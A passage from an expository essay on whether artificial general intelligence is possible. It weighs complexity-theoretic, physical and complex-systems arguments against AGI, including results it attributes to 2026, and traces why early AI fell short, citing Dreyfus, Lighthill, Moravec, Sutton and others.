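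The hardness hypotheses also lacked the independent support that measurements of heat and electricity gave to the impossibility of perpetual motion. Researchers derived many consequences from the hypotheses, but most were claims that some other problem had no fast method, and the evidence was again that nobody had found one. This widened the search, because a fast method for any of those problems would have refuted the original hypothesis. But the searchers had much the same training and tools, so their failures were not independent.

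### When the limit was real

Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, called matrices, takes n³ multiplications by the obvious method. Better methods have lowered the exponent. According to Bill Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026), it fell to 2.807 in 1969 and 2.376 in 1990, but only to 2.371 by August 2026. An observer could reasonably have concluded from those 36 years that the exponent was close to its limit, but OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 that October.

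The following month OpenAI proved that no method that works by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing can get the exponent below 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) gives the minimum as n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Many experts had been confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls doubting this because he saw no strong argument for it. Both failures had looked like the same slow progress, but researchers were stuck near 2.37 for so long because they lacked knowledge, and they failed to reach 2 because methods of this kind can't.

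The table lists some beliefs of this kind that people have settled.

| Belief | What happened |
|---|---|
| Multiplying n-digit numbers takes about n² steps | False: Karatsuba's method, about 1960 |
| No fast method can guarantee a round trip less than 1.5 times the shortest* | False: beaten by a factor of 10⁻³⁶ in 2020, after 44 years |
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | False: October 2026 |
| All-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps | False: October 2026 |
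| 3-SAT takes exponential time | False: October 2026 |
| Matrix multiplication has an exponent of 2 | False for arithmetic methods: November 2026 |
| Approximate answers to certain puzzles are hard to find (the Unique Games Conjecture) | True: October 2026 |

*For trips on which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Some experts held this belief and others doubted it.

This table can't give a reliable success rate because it includes only beliefs that someone has settled. Finding one faster method is usually easier than proving that none can exist, so true beliefs that a problem is hard tend to stay unsettled and be missing from lists like this one.

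### P versus NP

The most important of the open conjectures is that P is not equal to NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps such as n² or n³ for an input of length n. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP, and a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP, making the two classes equal.

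The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that P and NP differ, but refuting it does not show that they are the same. A method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis and still be far slower than any polynomial-time method when n is large. OpenAI's method is much slower than that. Fortnow adds that the method does not help with many other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest round trip through n cities. Translating those problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

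The refutations do weaken one argument for P ≠ NP, that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. About two years before the refutations, Gasarch wrote down why he believed P ≠ NP and the three hypotheses that turned out to be false, and he published the list in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). For all four, he noted that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he called worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". He found another reason for P ≠ NP more compelling, that a fast method for one NP-complete problem would solve everything in NP. He wished for a comparable theorem behind the other three.

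His other reason also depends partly on failure. Thousands of problems in scheduling, logistics, biology and elsewhere are equivalent to 3-SAT, so people in many fields have in effect been searching for the same fast algorithm, often without knowing it. By Gasarch's count, only 15 to 20 problems were equivalent to 3SUM. P versus NP has therefore had more people from more fields working on it than 3SUM had, and they are less likely to have all missed the same idea.

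The size of the improvement matters too. Lowering the exponent slightly is enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis, and that is all the AI did. To show that P equals NP, someone would have to replace an exponential method with a polynomial one. Researchers are more likely to have all missed a saving of 2 per cent than one that large. Someone who believed P ≠ NP only because of the failed searches should be somewhat less sure now, but the three refutations are not a good reason to expect that P = NP.

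People have also failed for decades to prove that P and NP differ. In June 2026 Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity (2026) that there was no viable approach to the question. He thought people would also fail at much simpler questions, such as showing that SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, has no quadratic-time algorithm. In November he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that P versus NP needs new techniques, which he did not expect AI to find on its own. Aaronson became more hopeful later that month, after OpenAI and Anthropic had proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is above 2. He had never expected the matrix multiplication proof to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP, which he now felt was "not far".

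## Checking the arguments that AGI cannot be built

One well-known argument against AGI relies on problems in NP having no fast solution, so the refutations of 2026 might seem to undermine it. Other arguments appeal to the physics of the brain or the limits of mathematics. Le Conte and Newcomb went wrong when they drew conclusions about a particular kind of machine from a sound law, and the arguments about AGI need checking at the same step.

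### What physics allows

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the laws of physics imply that AGI "must be possible", however long people have failed to build it. His argument, in an essay abridged on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), rests on the universality of computation. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate, to any desired precision, whatever the laws of physics make an object do. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do everything a brain does.

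The philosopher John Searle objected that people have always compared the mind to the latest machine, such as the steam engine or the telegraph, and that the computer is just another metaphor. Deutsch replies that universality is not a metaphor, because the known laws of physics imply that a computer can imitate every other object, and no law ever implied that about a telegraph.

Anyone who rejects his conclusion must believe either that thinking is not a physical process or that the brain uses physics no computer can emulate. The physicist Roger Penrose suspects the latter. He starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Mathematicians, he argues, can see that the statement is true, so they cannot be following those rules. But they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody knows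 that about whatever rules a mathematician's brain follows. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Penrose still allows thinking to be a kind of computation, though not one ordinary computers can perform. Deutsch finds this implausible and says most researchers in quantum computing agree.

Deutsch's argument rests on a law and seems right, but "enough time and memory" can be a great deal. The direct way to emulate 300 two-state quantum particles on an ordinary computer is to store 2^300 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer wouldn't need to store all those numbers, and thinking probably doesn't depend on such fine detail. But an engineer can't work out from universality alone how much detail is enough, or how much time and memory it would take.

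It also doesn't show that anyone will find the program. Deutsch had a separate reason for hope. He believes that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the recipe for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The two genomes differ at roughly 35 million single letters, or about 9 megabytes at two bits a letter, which is smaller than many phone apps. But those letters modify an ape's brain, which nobody knows how to program either. Even a short program can be very hard to find, since there are 2^70,000,000 possible files of that length. The DNA suggests that the missing piece may be small, but that is only weak evidence that people will find it soon.

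### The brain as an existence proof

Universality helps only if something in nature can think. The human brain can, using about 1.4 kilograms of tissue and 20 watts of power, so any argument against AGI that would also rule out brains is wrong.

The existence of brains doesn't settle whether or when people can build a machine that does the same thing with other materials, just as the existence of birds didn't settle it for flight. Engineers have some advantages. A large data centre can draw 200 megawatts, ten million times as much power as a brain, so its computers can be far less efficient. The way brains came about may be more of an obstacle, because evolution took billions of years to produce them and each one then needs years of childhood to develop.

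Still, brains evolved without anyone first working out a theory of how they think. That is a problem for the next argument, which assumes an engineer would need such a theory.

### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, now in a second edition), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) sets out the first edition's argument premise by premise. Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. They argue that the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can model a complex system well enough to make such predictions.

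Landgrebe and Smith argue that averaging a complex system's behaviour over space and time loses information about it, and that what the system does next depends on more than its last step or two. Statistical methods therefore have nothing stable to learn from. A conversation, for example, depends on what the speakers know, what they intend at that moment and everything they have said so far. Landgrebe and Smith infer that no set of examples could be adequate for training a machine to converse. They also reject approximate models, because the errors grow exponentially. An error of one part in a billion that doubled every tenth of a second would grow to the size of the whole signal in about three seconds.

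Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems with the claim that no method ever could. Their conclusion needs the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. Their standard is the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it by showing that the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of that kind. They concede that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that AGI would take a bigger advance than calculus, and they think leading scientists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg have ruled out such an advance. Newcomb's claim was also limited to what was known at the time,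 but he said so openly by referring to "known substances".

Rapaport's other reply, that AGI may not need a perfect model of the brain even if nobody can build one, seems more damaging. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars require the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, so Rapaport would ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities without any such proof. People also manage with incomplete models of the world. Rapaport borrows the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a balloonist, who would fly no better by tracking every atom of gas.

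Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a balloon is a special case, because its pilot needs to know only the average pressure and temperature of the gas, whereas a mind has no such averages. This is the strongest part of their case, but building something that does the same job as a system doesn't require predicting that system. Errors in weather forecasts also grow quickly, so no model can predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next year, but a model can still simulate realistic weather for that time of year. Likewise, a machine can hold a sensible conversation without predicting what two particular people would have said. Two people with the same upbringing would also say different things, and both would be intelligent.

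The argument therefore rests on what engineers can do today, despite the comparison with perpetual motion. It also does not cover every design, because it assumes that AGI must emulate a brain. An engineer can train a neural network without writing down a theory of the brain. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, and the engineer may still not understand how it works.

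The book also predicted that no one could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. In 2024, Rapaport was already saying that ChatGPT arguably did respond in this way, though he thought it understood nothing. He shared some of the book's doubts, and expected that statistical learning would need help from explicit programming before a machine could really reason. AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis makes his doubt about statistical learning harder to hold. Chatbots still misread some conversations, as people do, but engineers have built machines that converse even though there is no mathematical theory of conversation.

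### A theorem about learning from people

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more exact argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they don't dispute universality, but they claim that finding the program would take too long.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program of at most K bits that behaves roughly as people do. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set that people might display in situation s, the program A succeeds if

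P(A's behaviour is in Bₛ) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n),

where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia may also fail most of the time, as long as her chance of success doesn't shrink faster than that either.

This is a very low standard. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, so a random guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program would need to succeed only 1.01 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no method can reliably meet even this standard in polynomial time, a result they call the Ingenia Theorem.

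The proof shows that Dr Ingenia's method could be used to solve another problem. A source produces strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a small, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, she could run it on examples from the source and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did noticeably better than a coin toss, the labels must be predictable. If repeated runs produced no such program, the labels are almost certainly unpredictable.

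But telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. This follows from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022). Because the reductions use random choices, the theorem depends on the assumption that at least one problem in NP has no fast method, even if the method may choose randomly and make occasional errors. This assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP, is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe both, but nobody has proved either.

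The proof also depends on the limit of K bits. The promise only concerns programs up to that size, so a larger program might predict the labels even when no small one can. A method that returned larger programs would then give the wrong answer, and the proof would fail. This is a serious restriction, because engineers can usually buy more memory. Hirahara's result lies between the case where the learner's program must have a prescribed form and the case where any efficient program is allowed. For learning in general, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) describes the link with NP-hardness as still "elusive" despite sustained efforts.

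### Which behaviour the theorem describes

The main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) is that the theorem isn't about people. The informal argument describes examples of human behaviour, but the proof uses examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including sources unlike anything a person does. It shows that no fast method can learn from all of them. Computer scientists had known for decades that some sources are too hard to learn from. The claim about AGI requires human behaviour to be one of these hard sources, but the proof uses no facts about human behaviour.

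To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a collection that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof still works, so learning to label those photographs should be intractable too, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. By the same argument, even learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones would be intractable.

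Guerzhoy compares the theorem's argument to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because 3-SAT is hard in general. But if each condition in the puzzle names only two variables, the puzzle can be solved quickly. Le Conte made a similar mistake with his enlarged birds.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. Chess players obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges and objects rather than random dots. Many learning methods suit certain kinds of structure even before training. For instance, the networks that first did well on ImageNet check every part of a picture for the same small patterns. So a method may be able to learn what people do even if it cannot learn everything.

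Defenders of the theorem could reply that human behaviour has no such limits. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can think of endlessly many new things and can carry out any computation with pen and paper. If so, examples of human behaviour might include the hard sources. Guerzhoy answers that people may only ever carry out algorithms close to known ones, and that the written working would often make an algorithm easier to learn. Nobody could learn from some examples, such as messages encrypted with a secret key. But another person couldn't predict those messages either, so failing to predict them doesn't make a machine less human-like.

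Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. To repair the theorem, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and then prove from that definition that human-like behaviour is hard to learn. He thinks this may be impossible in practice. Until someone does it, the theorem gives no reason to lower the odds of AGI.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that their theorem covers any method. That is true in the sense that it puts no limit on what Dr Ingenia does with her examples, but it assumes that she learns only from examples of behaviour. Engineers can also use other information. DeepMind's AlphaZero became a superhuman chess player in 2017 by playing against itself, without human games, and a program that searches for proofs can learn from a proof checker. Even a repaired theorem would therefore not rule out every design.

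Van Rooij and colleagues write that the AIs people build fail even the theorem's low standard, which is hard to reconcile with experience of existing systems. When a language model chooses the next piece of a text from tens of thousands of possibilities, it matches the human writer far more often than a random guess would. Its replies to ordinary questions are also far more likely than a random string of words to be something a person might say. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that such tests are too easy and that the likeness disappears under rigorous ones. Stricter tests have exposed real differences between people and machines. But if every success counts as evidence that the test was too easy, no result could ever count against the theorem's application to people.

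They also predict that, for the next few decades, no AI is likely to have even one general human capacity, such as language or reasoning. Whether or not the systems of 2026 have such a capacity as they define it, those systems perform far better than chance.

### What the refutations of 2026 change

The refutations do not undermine the theorem itself, which assumes that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time method, even a randomized one. The new methods for 3-SAT still take more than polynomial time, and 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths already had polynomial-time methods. If anything, the proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP makes the assumption a little more credible.

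The refutations do weaken a further step, in which van Rooij and colleagues infer that learning would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data for situations of human complexity. Given the usual assumption, NP-hardness means only that the time needed for the worst cases eventually outgrows every polynomial, and this could happen at any size of n. A method that took 2^(n/1000) steps would not be polynomial, yet it would need only about a thousand steps when n is 10,000. A polynomial method that took n^100 steps would need 10^400. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had given some reason to expect NP-hard problems to become hopeless quickly as n grows, and that reason is gone. The new 3-SAT methods are useless in practice, though, so they don't help engineers. Even if the hypothesis had been true, the lack of a figure for n would be a problem for the argument.

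The existence of the human brain is a further difficulty for arguments of this kind. In his paper on scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy points out that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human language. If P ≠ NP implies that producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He would rather doubt P ≠ NP. It seems simpler to doubt that the task is intractable, since NP-hardness concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and evolution had to produce only one kind of creature.

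The unlikely event isn't absurd, though, because if intelligence arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, anyone wondering about it would still be living on that planet. So we can't conclude from the existence of brains that evolution was likely to produce them.

Luck cannot explain how children learn to speak, because billions of them have done it within a few years, from far less language than any chatbot trains on. Learning to behave like a person is therefore tractable for a learner that starts with a human brain. At most, evolution was lucky to find that starting point. Engineers have to find their own, but unlike evolution they can study working brains and learn from what people have written.

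## Working out why early AI failed: missing ideas or missing computing power

If none of the arguments against AGI holds up, something else must explain why nobody had built it after decades of trying. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon had already guessed at the answer when they proposed the first big AI project, a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They wrote that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to imitate many of the brain's higher functions, but that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity". They thought nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines. Researchers were still arguing sixty years later about whether the main obstacle had been missing ideas or missing computing power.

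### The record from 1956

The Dartmouth aims are easy to exaggerate. Gabriel (2024) quotes the proposal in *AI*. It was for ten people to spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could solve, and improve themselves. The organisers hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these.

Bolder predictions soon followed, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine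 did so in that time. Also in 1960, a ten-year-old beginner beat the chess program that Simon had helped to write. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

Five American government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in a 1966 review that the work had produced very little of use. Britain's Science Research Council then asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI as a whole. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey, which took him two months, and replies from researchers. He found that no part of the field had had the impact researchers once promised. British universities and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. American funding also declined in the 1970s.

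Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement with a long list of rules. One rule in Mycin, a medical program, identified bacteria as *Bacteroides*, with a confidence of 0.6, if they were rod-shaped, lived without oxygen and did not hold Gram's stain. By 1988 several companies that sold such systems had lost money or closed. But a New York Times report that Gabriel quotes blamed this mostly on bad business decisions, especially selling special computers that cost $50,000 to $100,000 and served one person at a time. Like Langley's two launches, these failures are weak evidence about whether the technology could work.

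### What Dreyfus thought computers could not do

Brey (2001) describes how the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, who worked there, to assess the AI research that Simon and Allen Newell were leading. Dreyfus noticed that work on games, problem solving and translation had all succeeded quickly on easy tasks and then achieved very little. The researchers saw the early successes as the first steps on a continuous path to human intelligence. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

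Dreyfus thought people had abilities that the programs lacked. In one of Simon's studies, a chess player first said he noticed an undefended rook, and only then worked through possible moves. A program could also work through moves, which Dreyfus called "counting out". But the player had not found the rook by checking every piece in turn, and a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Dreyfus thought that a vague awareness of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook.

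Everyday situations seemed even harder for programs to handle. Someone betting on a horse usually needs to know only its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally it matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such fact, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss one that decided the race.

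Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could do rote tasks and simple formal ones, such as easy logic, and make a little headway with chess and difficult proofs. He called everyday activities such as using language "totally intractable" for them. He thought progress on those activities would need an entirely different kind of computer, and the only example was the brain.

Dreyfus expected more than just the programs of 1965 to fail, but he didn't claim that no machine could ever think. His comparison with alchemy left room for eventual success, since he pointed out that people did eventually turn lead into gold by working on the nucleus. He also granted that a digital computer with enough time and memory could simulate the physics of a brain, which is close to Deutsch's argument from universality. But he thought this was impractical, because nobody knew the equations and solving them would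 take far too long.

Dreyfus's argument assumes that a program must handle relevant facts one at a time, as explicit statements, so it does not cover every program a digital computer can run. Seymour Papert of MIT objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe none could. Dreyfus and his brother later described a rival school of AI that simulated neurons and took learning, rather than problem solving, as its model of intelligence. A simulated network runs on an ordinary computer and can respond to many weak cues at once without anybody listing them. Dreyfus had a good case against Simon and Newell's methods, but he blamed the computer for a limit that may have belonged only to those methods.

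### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave a more mathematical explanation. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it faces

bᵈ

possible sequences, a number that grows explosively with d. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so looking one move further takes 30 times as much work. (A move here means one player's turn.) A computer a thousand times as fast could look only two moves further. Lighthill wrote that this "combinatorial explosion" had quickly cancelled the benefit of faster computers in theorem proving, and he expected it to defeat general-purpose programs too.

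Some programs did avoid the combinatorial explosion when their designers built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject. Dendral used detailed facts about chemistry to work out the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments. But people had supplied this knowledge, and it didn't help with other subjects. Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, impressed many researchers. Lighthill noted that it needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation on this tiny subject, and thought a wider one would bring the explosion back.

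His case was about the methods in use and the next twenty-five years, which is as far ahead as most funders look, and he did not claim that AGI was impossible. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", and that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a general system that learned from a large store of knowledge. He refused to speculate about anything later, though he did suggest, without arguing for it, that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself.

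McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth organisers, agreed that something was missing but disagreed about what it was. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He thought the harder problem was how to represent knowledge about the world inside a program. He also attributed some of the failed predictions to the general schemes that someone invented every so often, such as Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver, which were supposed to solve any problem once a person had supplied the relevant facts. The inventors set dates on the mistaken assumption that their scheme was adequate. McCarthy expected that one of these schemes would eventually work, but wished that their inventors would be more guarded.

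### Missing ideas: Deutsch, Goertzel and Yudkowsky

Deutsch was harsher than McCarthy. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School published in 2012, he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been. He blamed a mistaken philosophy of knowledge, which led many researchers to assume that a mind draws its ideas from experience or learns them from rewards and punishments. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses. He thinks that no existing program can create new explanations this way, and that nobody knows how to write one that could. He compared trying to get ideas out of experience and rewards to trying to cure infections by balancing the body's humours. He thought a single idea might solve the problem, but it would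 have to be "one of the best ideas ever".

Whether the field had made progress depends on this definition. Programs that play chess or recognise speech do not create explanations, so Deutsch gives them no credit however good they become. Someone who counted separate abilities would see slow improvement. Deutsch's diagnosis also fits any record of failure, because he expects failure every year until the great idea arrives. He does make one risky prediction, that learning from data and rewards will not produce AGI at any scale.

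Ben Goertzel, who led an AGI project called OpenCog, gave more ordinary reasons in a reply that year, *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*: computers had been too weak, funders had paid for very little work on general intelligence, and nobody had managed to combine the parts of a mind. Goertzel thought a mind needs many processes, such as perception, memory and reasoning, that help one another, so the parts can look unimpressive until they all work together. Chanute had said much the same about flight. OpenCog was an attempt to combine such processes, so Goertzel had an interest in this diagnosis.

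Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, used a parable, *Artificial Addition* (2007), to argue that AI was missing an insight. He imagined a world in which people can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Their engineers build calculators that store a list of sums, typed in by experts, for numbers up to a hundred. The calculators report an error when asked for two hundred plus two hundred. Some people want to store more sums, and others want a machine that learns sums by watching apples or reading the web. Others propose copying evolution, or training neural networks without understanding how the networks add. One person says that calculators have only lacked computing power, and will match the brain on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning.

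The engineers are stuck because a list of sums grows too quickly to write out. A list of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 100 has 101² = 10,201 entries, and one for numbers of up to ten digits would need 10²⁰. Anyone who understands how to carry a digit can replace the list with a few lines of instructions. Yudkowsky thought all the plans were ways to avoid finding out what addition is, and that AI researchers were doing the same with intelligence.

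He also gave a real example. A burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but less strongly once you learn of a small earthquake nearby. Researchers invented dozens of awkward systems of logic to handle such cases. Judea Pearl then explained exactly why ordinary logic was the wrong tool, and his networks of probabilities handled all the cases in one way.

But one detail of the parable counts against its moral. The people in it can add, although nobody ever understood addition, because evolution found the method for them. A blind search can therefore supply an insight that the designers lack. Yudkowsky compared relying on this to shooting blindfolded at a distant target. The comparison is fair if the search can make only a few attempts, but with enough attempts it will eventually succeed. Whether an engineer can do without the insight thus depends partly on how much computing power the search takes.

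### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that computing power set the pace at which intelligent machines would arrive. To find out how much they needed, he started with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well. It reports edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to do the same job at one point. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), he therefore put the retina's work at

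1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that it does the work of 100 million MIPS.

From 1960 to 1990, AI programs typically ran at about 1 MIPS. At that speed, a computer would need more than three years to do what a brain does in one second, if Moravec was right. Computing power became a thousand times cheaper between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s, but researchers went from using $10 million machines to $10,000 ones, so they got more computers instead of faster ones. More generous funding would not have been enough, because a machine a thousand times as powerful would still have had only a hundred-thousandth of the power that Moravec thought necessary.

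His estimate was rough. The rest of the brain may not work like the retina, and a cleverer vision program might use fewer instructions. The estimate also kept rising. In 1976 he thought a machine would need about a million times the power of existing computers, or roughly a million MIPS. A later estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, was 10 million, and by 1998 it was 100 million. Each tenfold rise adds little more than three years to the wait if computing power doubles every year, as he thought it was doing by then. From the 100 MIPS of a personal computer in 1997, yearly doubling would reach 100 million MIPS in about 2017, and doubling every eighteen months would reach it in about 2027.

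Moravec tried to check his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3 million MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This barely tests the estimate, since Moravec could have found a third or a three-hundredth plausible too.

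The history of computer chess is better evidence. Programs' ratings rose steadily from about 800 points in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas, large collections of openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves that machines could examine. By Lighthill's arithmetic, an increase of that size lets a program look fewer than five moves further ahead, and a method for skipping moves that cannot affect the choice roughly doubles that at best. Lighthill missed that computers would improve quickly enough for programs to keep looking further ahead, even though each extra move took far more computation.

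McCarthy rejected Moravec's view in his 1976 *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He wrote that there was no guarantee the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful, and he thought existing computers might be enough if programmed well. Moravec replied in *Ripples and Puddles* (2000) that this may sound plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, and just receiving that much overwhelmed the computers of the time.

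The thirty years at 1 MIPS are a little like an experiment, because researchers kept having new ideas while the computing power behind each program hardly changed. They achieved much less than they had hoped. In the 1990s the power rose a hundredfold, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive long distances, as Moravec would have predicted. But methods also changed in the 1990s, when programs came to rely more on statistics and less on rules, so the extra power may not explain all of the progress.

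### Methods that improve with computing power

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the choice of method and the amount of computing power are connected. Over seventy years of AI, he wrote, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power did much better in the long run. These methods were search in chess and, in Go, search combined with learning from games the program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers wanted their own insights to matter.

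Sutton argued that two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving as computers do. A list of rules that experts typed in does not, because a faster computer adds no rules to it. He chose his examples after the results were known, and people still made important design decisions in all of them. If he is right, though, Lighthill drew the wrong conclusion from Dendral. Lighthill saw that built-in knowledge worked best in 1972 and advised researchers to specialise further, but general methods may have been doing badly only because computers were slow.

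In the essay on birds and planes, Kokotajlo has a character make the bolder claim that a neural network's size and training time play the part that engine power and weight played for aircraft. In 2021 the largest networks were about a thousandth the size of a human brain. The character argues that once engineers could train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, AGI should be possible in principle, and working out the details should take only a few more years.

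Kokotajlo argues that more power makes a working design easier to find, in AI as in aircraft. He does not claim that any network will become intelligent if someone makes it large enough, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with a hundred times the power.

Critics answer that brains are intricate and poorly understood, with many features that artificial networks lack. Kokotajlo replies that brains would be this complicated even if a simple network ten times as large could do the same job. A brain ten times as large would need ten times as much energy and not fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably die before it had young. Evolution therefore produced complicated ways to save on size and training, just as it made birds more efficient than aircraft. To show that AGI is far off, critics would have to name a feature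 of the brain that AGI needs and that engineers will not soon find once they have large enough networks.

Kokotajlo suggested one reason why making networks larger might not be enough. People learn from far fewer examples than networks do, and nobody can give a machine millions of examples of how to run a company. This would remain a problem if even very large networks learned slowly. He thought the argument was good but was not convinced, because he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed the energy efficiency of birds.

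### What larger computers should have shown

These explanations all fit the record up to 1990, but they predict different results for a period when computing power grows quickly and methods stay much the same.

| Who | What was missing | What larger computers should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | A different kind of computer | A little progress in chess, almost none in everyday language |
| Lighthill | A way round the combinatorial explosion | Small gains, mostly in specialised programs |
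| Deutsch | A theory of how people create explanations | Better programs for particular tasks, but no step towards AGI |
| Yudkowsky | An understanding of intelligence | Programs that keep failing outside the cases they have stored |
| Goertzel | Computing power, money and a way to combine the parts | Better parts, but no AGI until someone combines them |
| Moravec | Computing power | Human skills, as computers approach the power of a brain |
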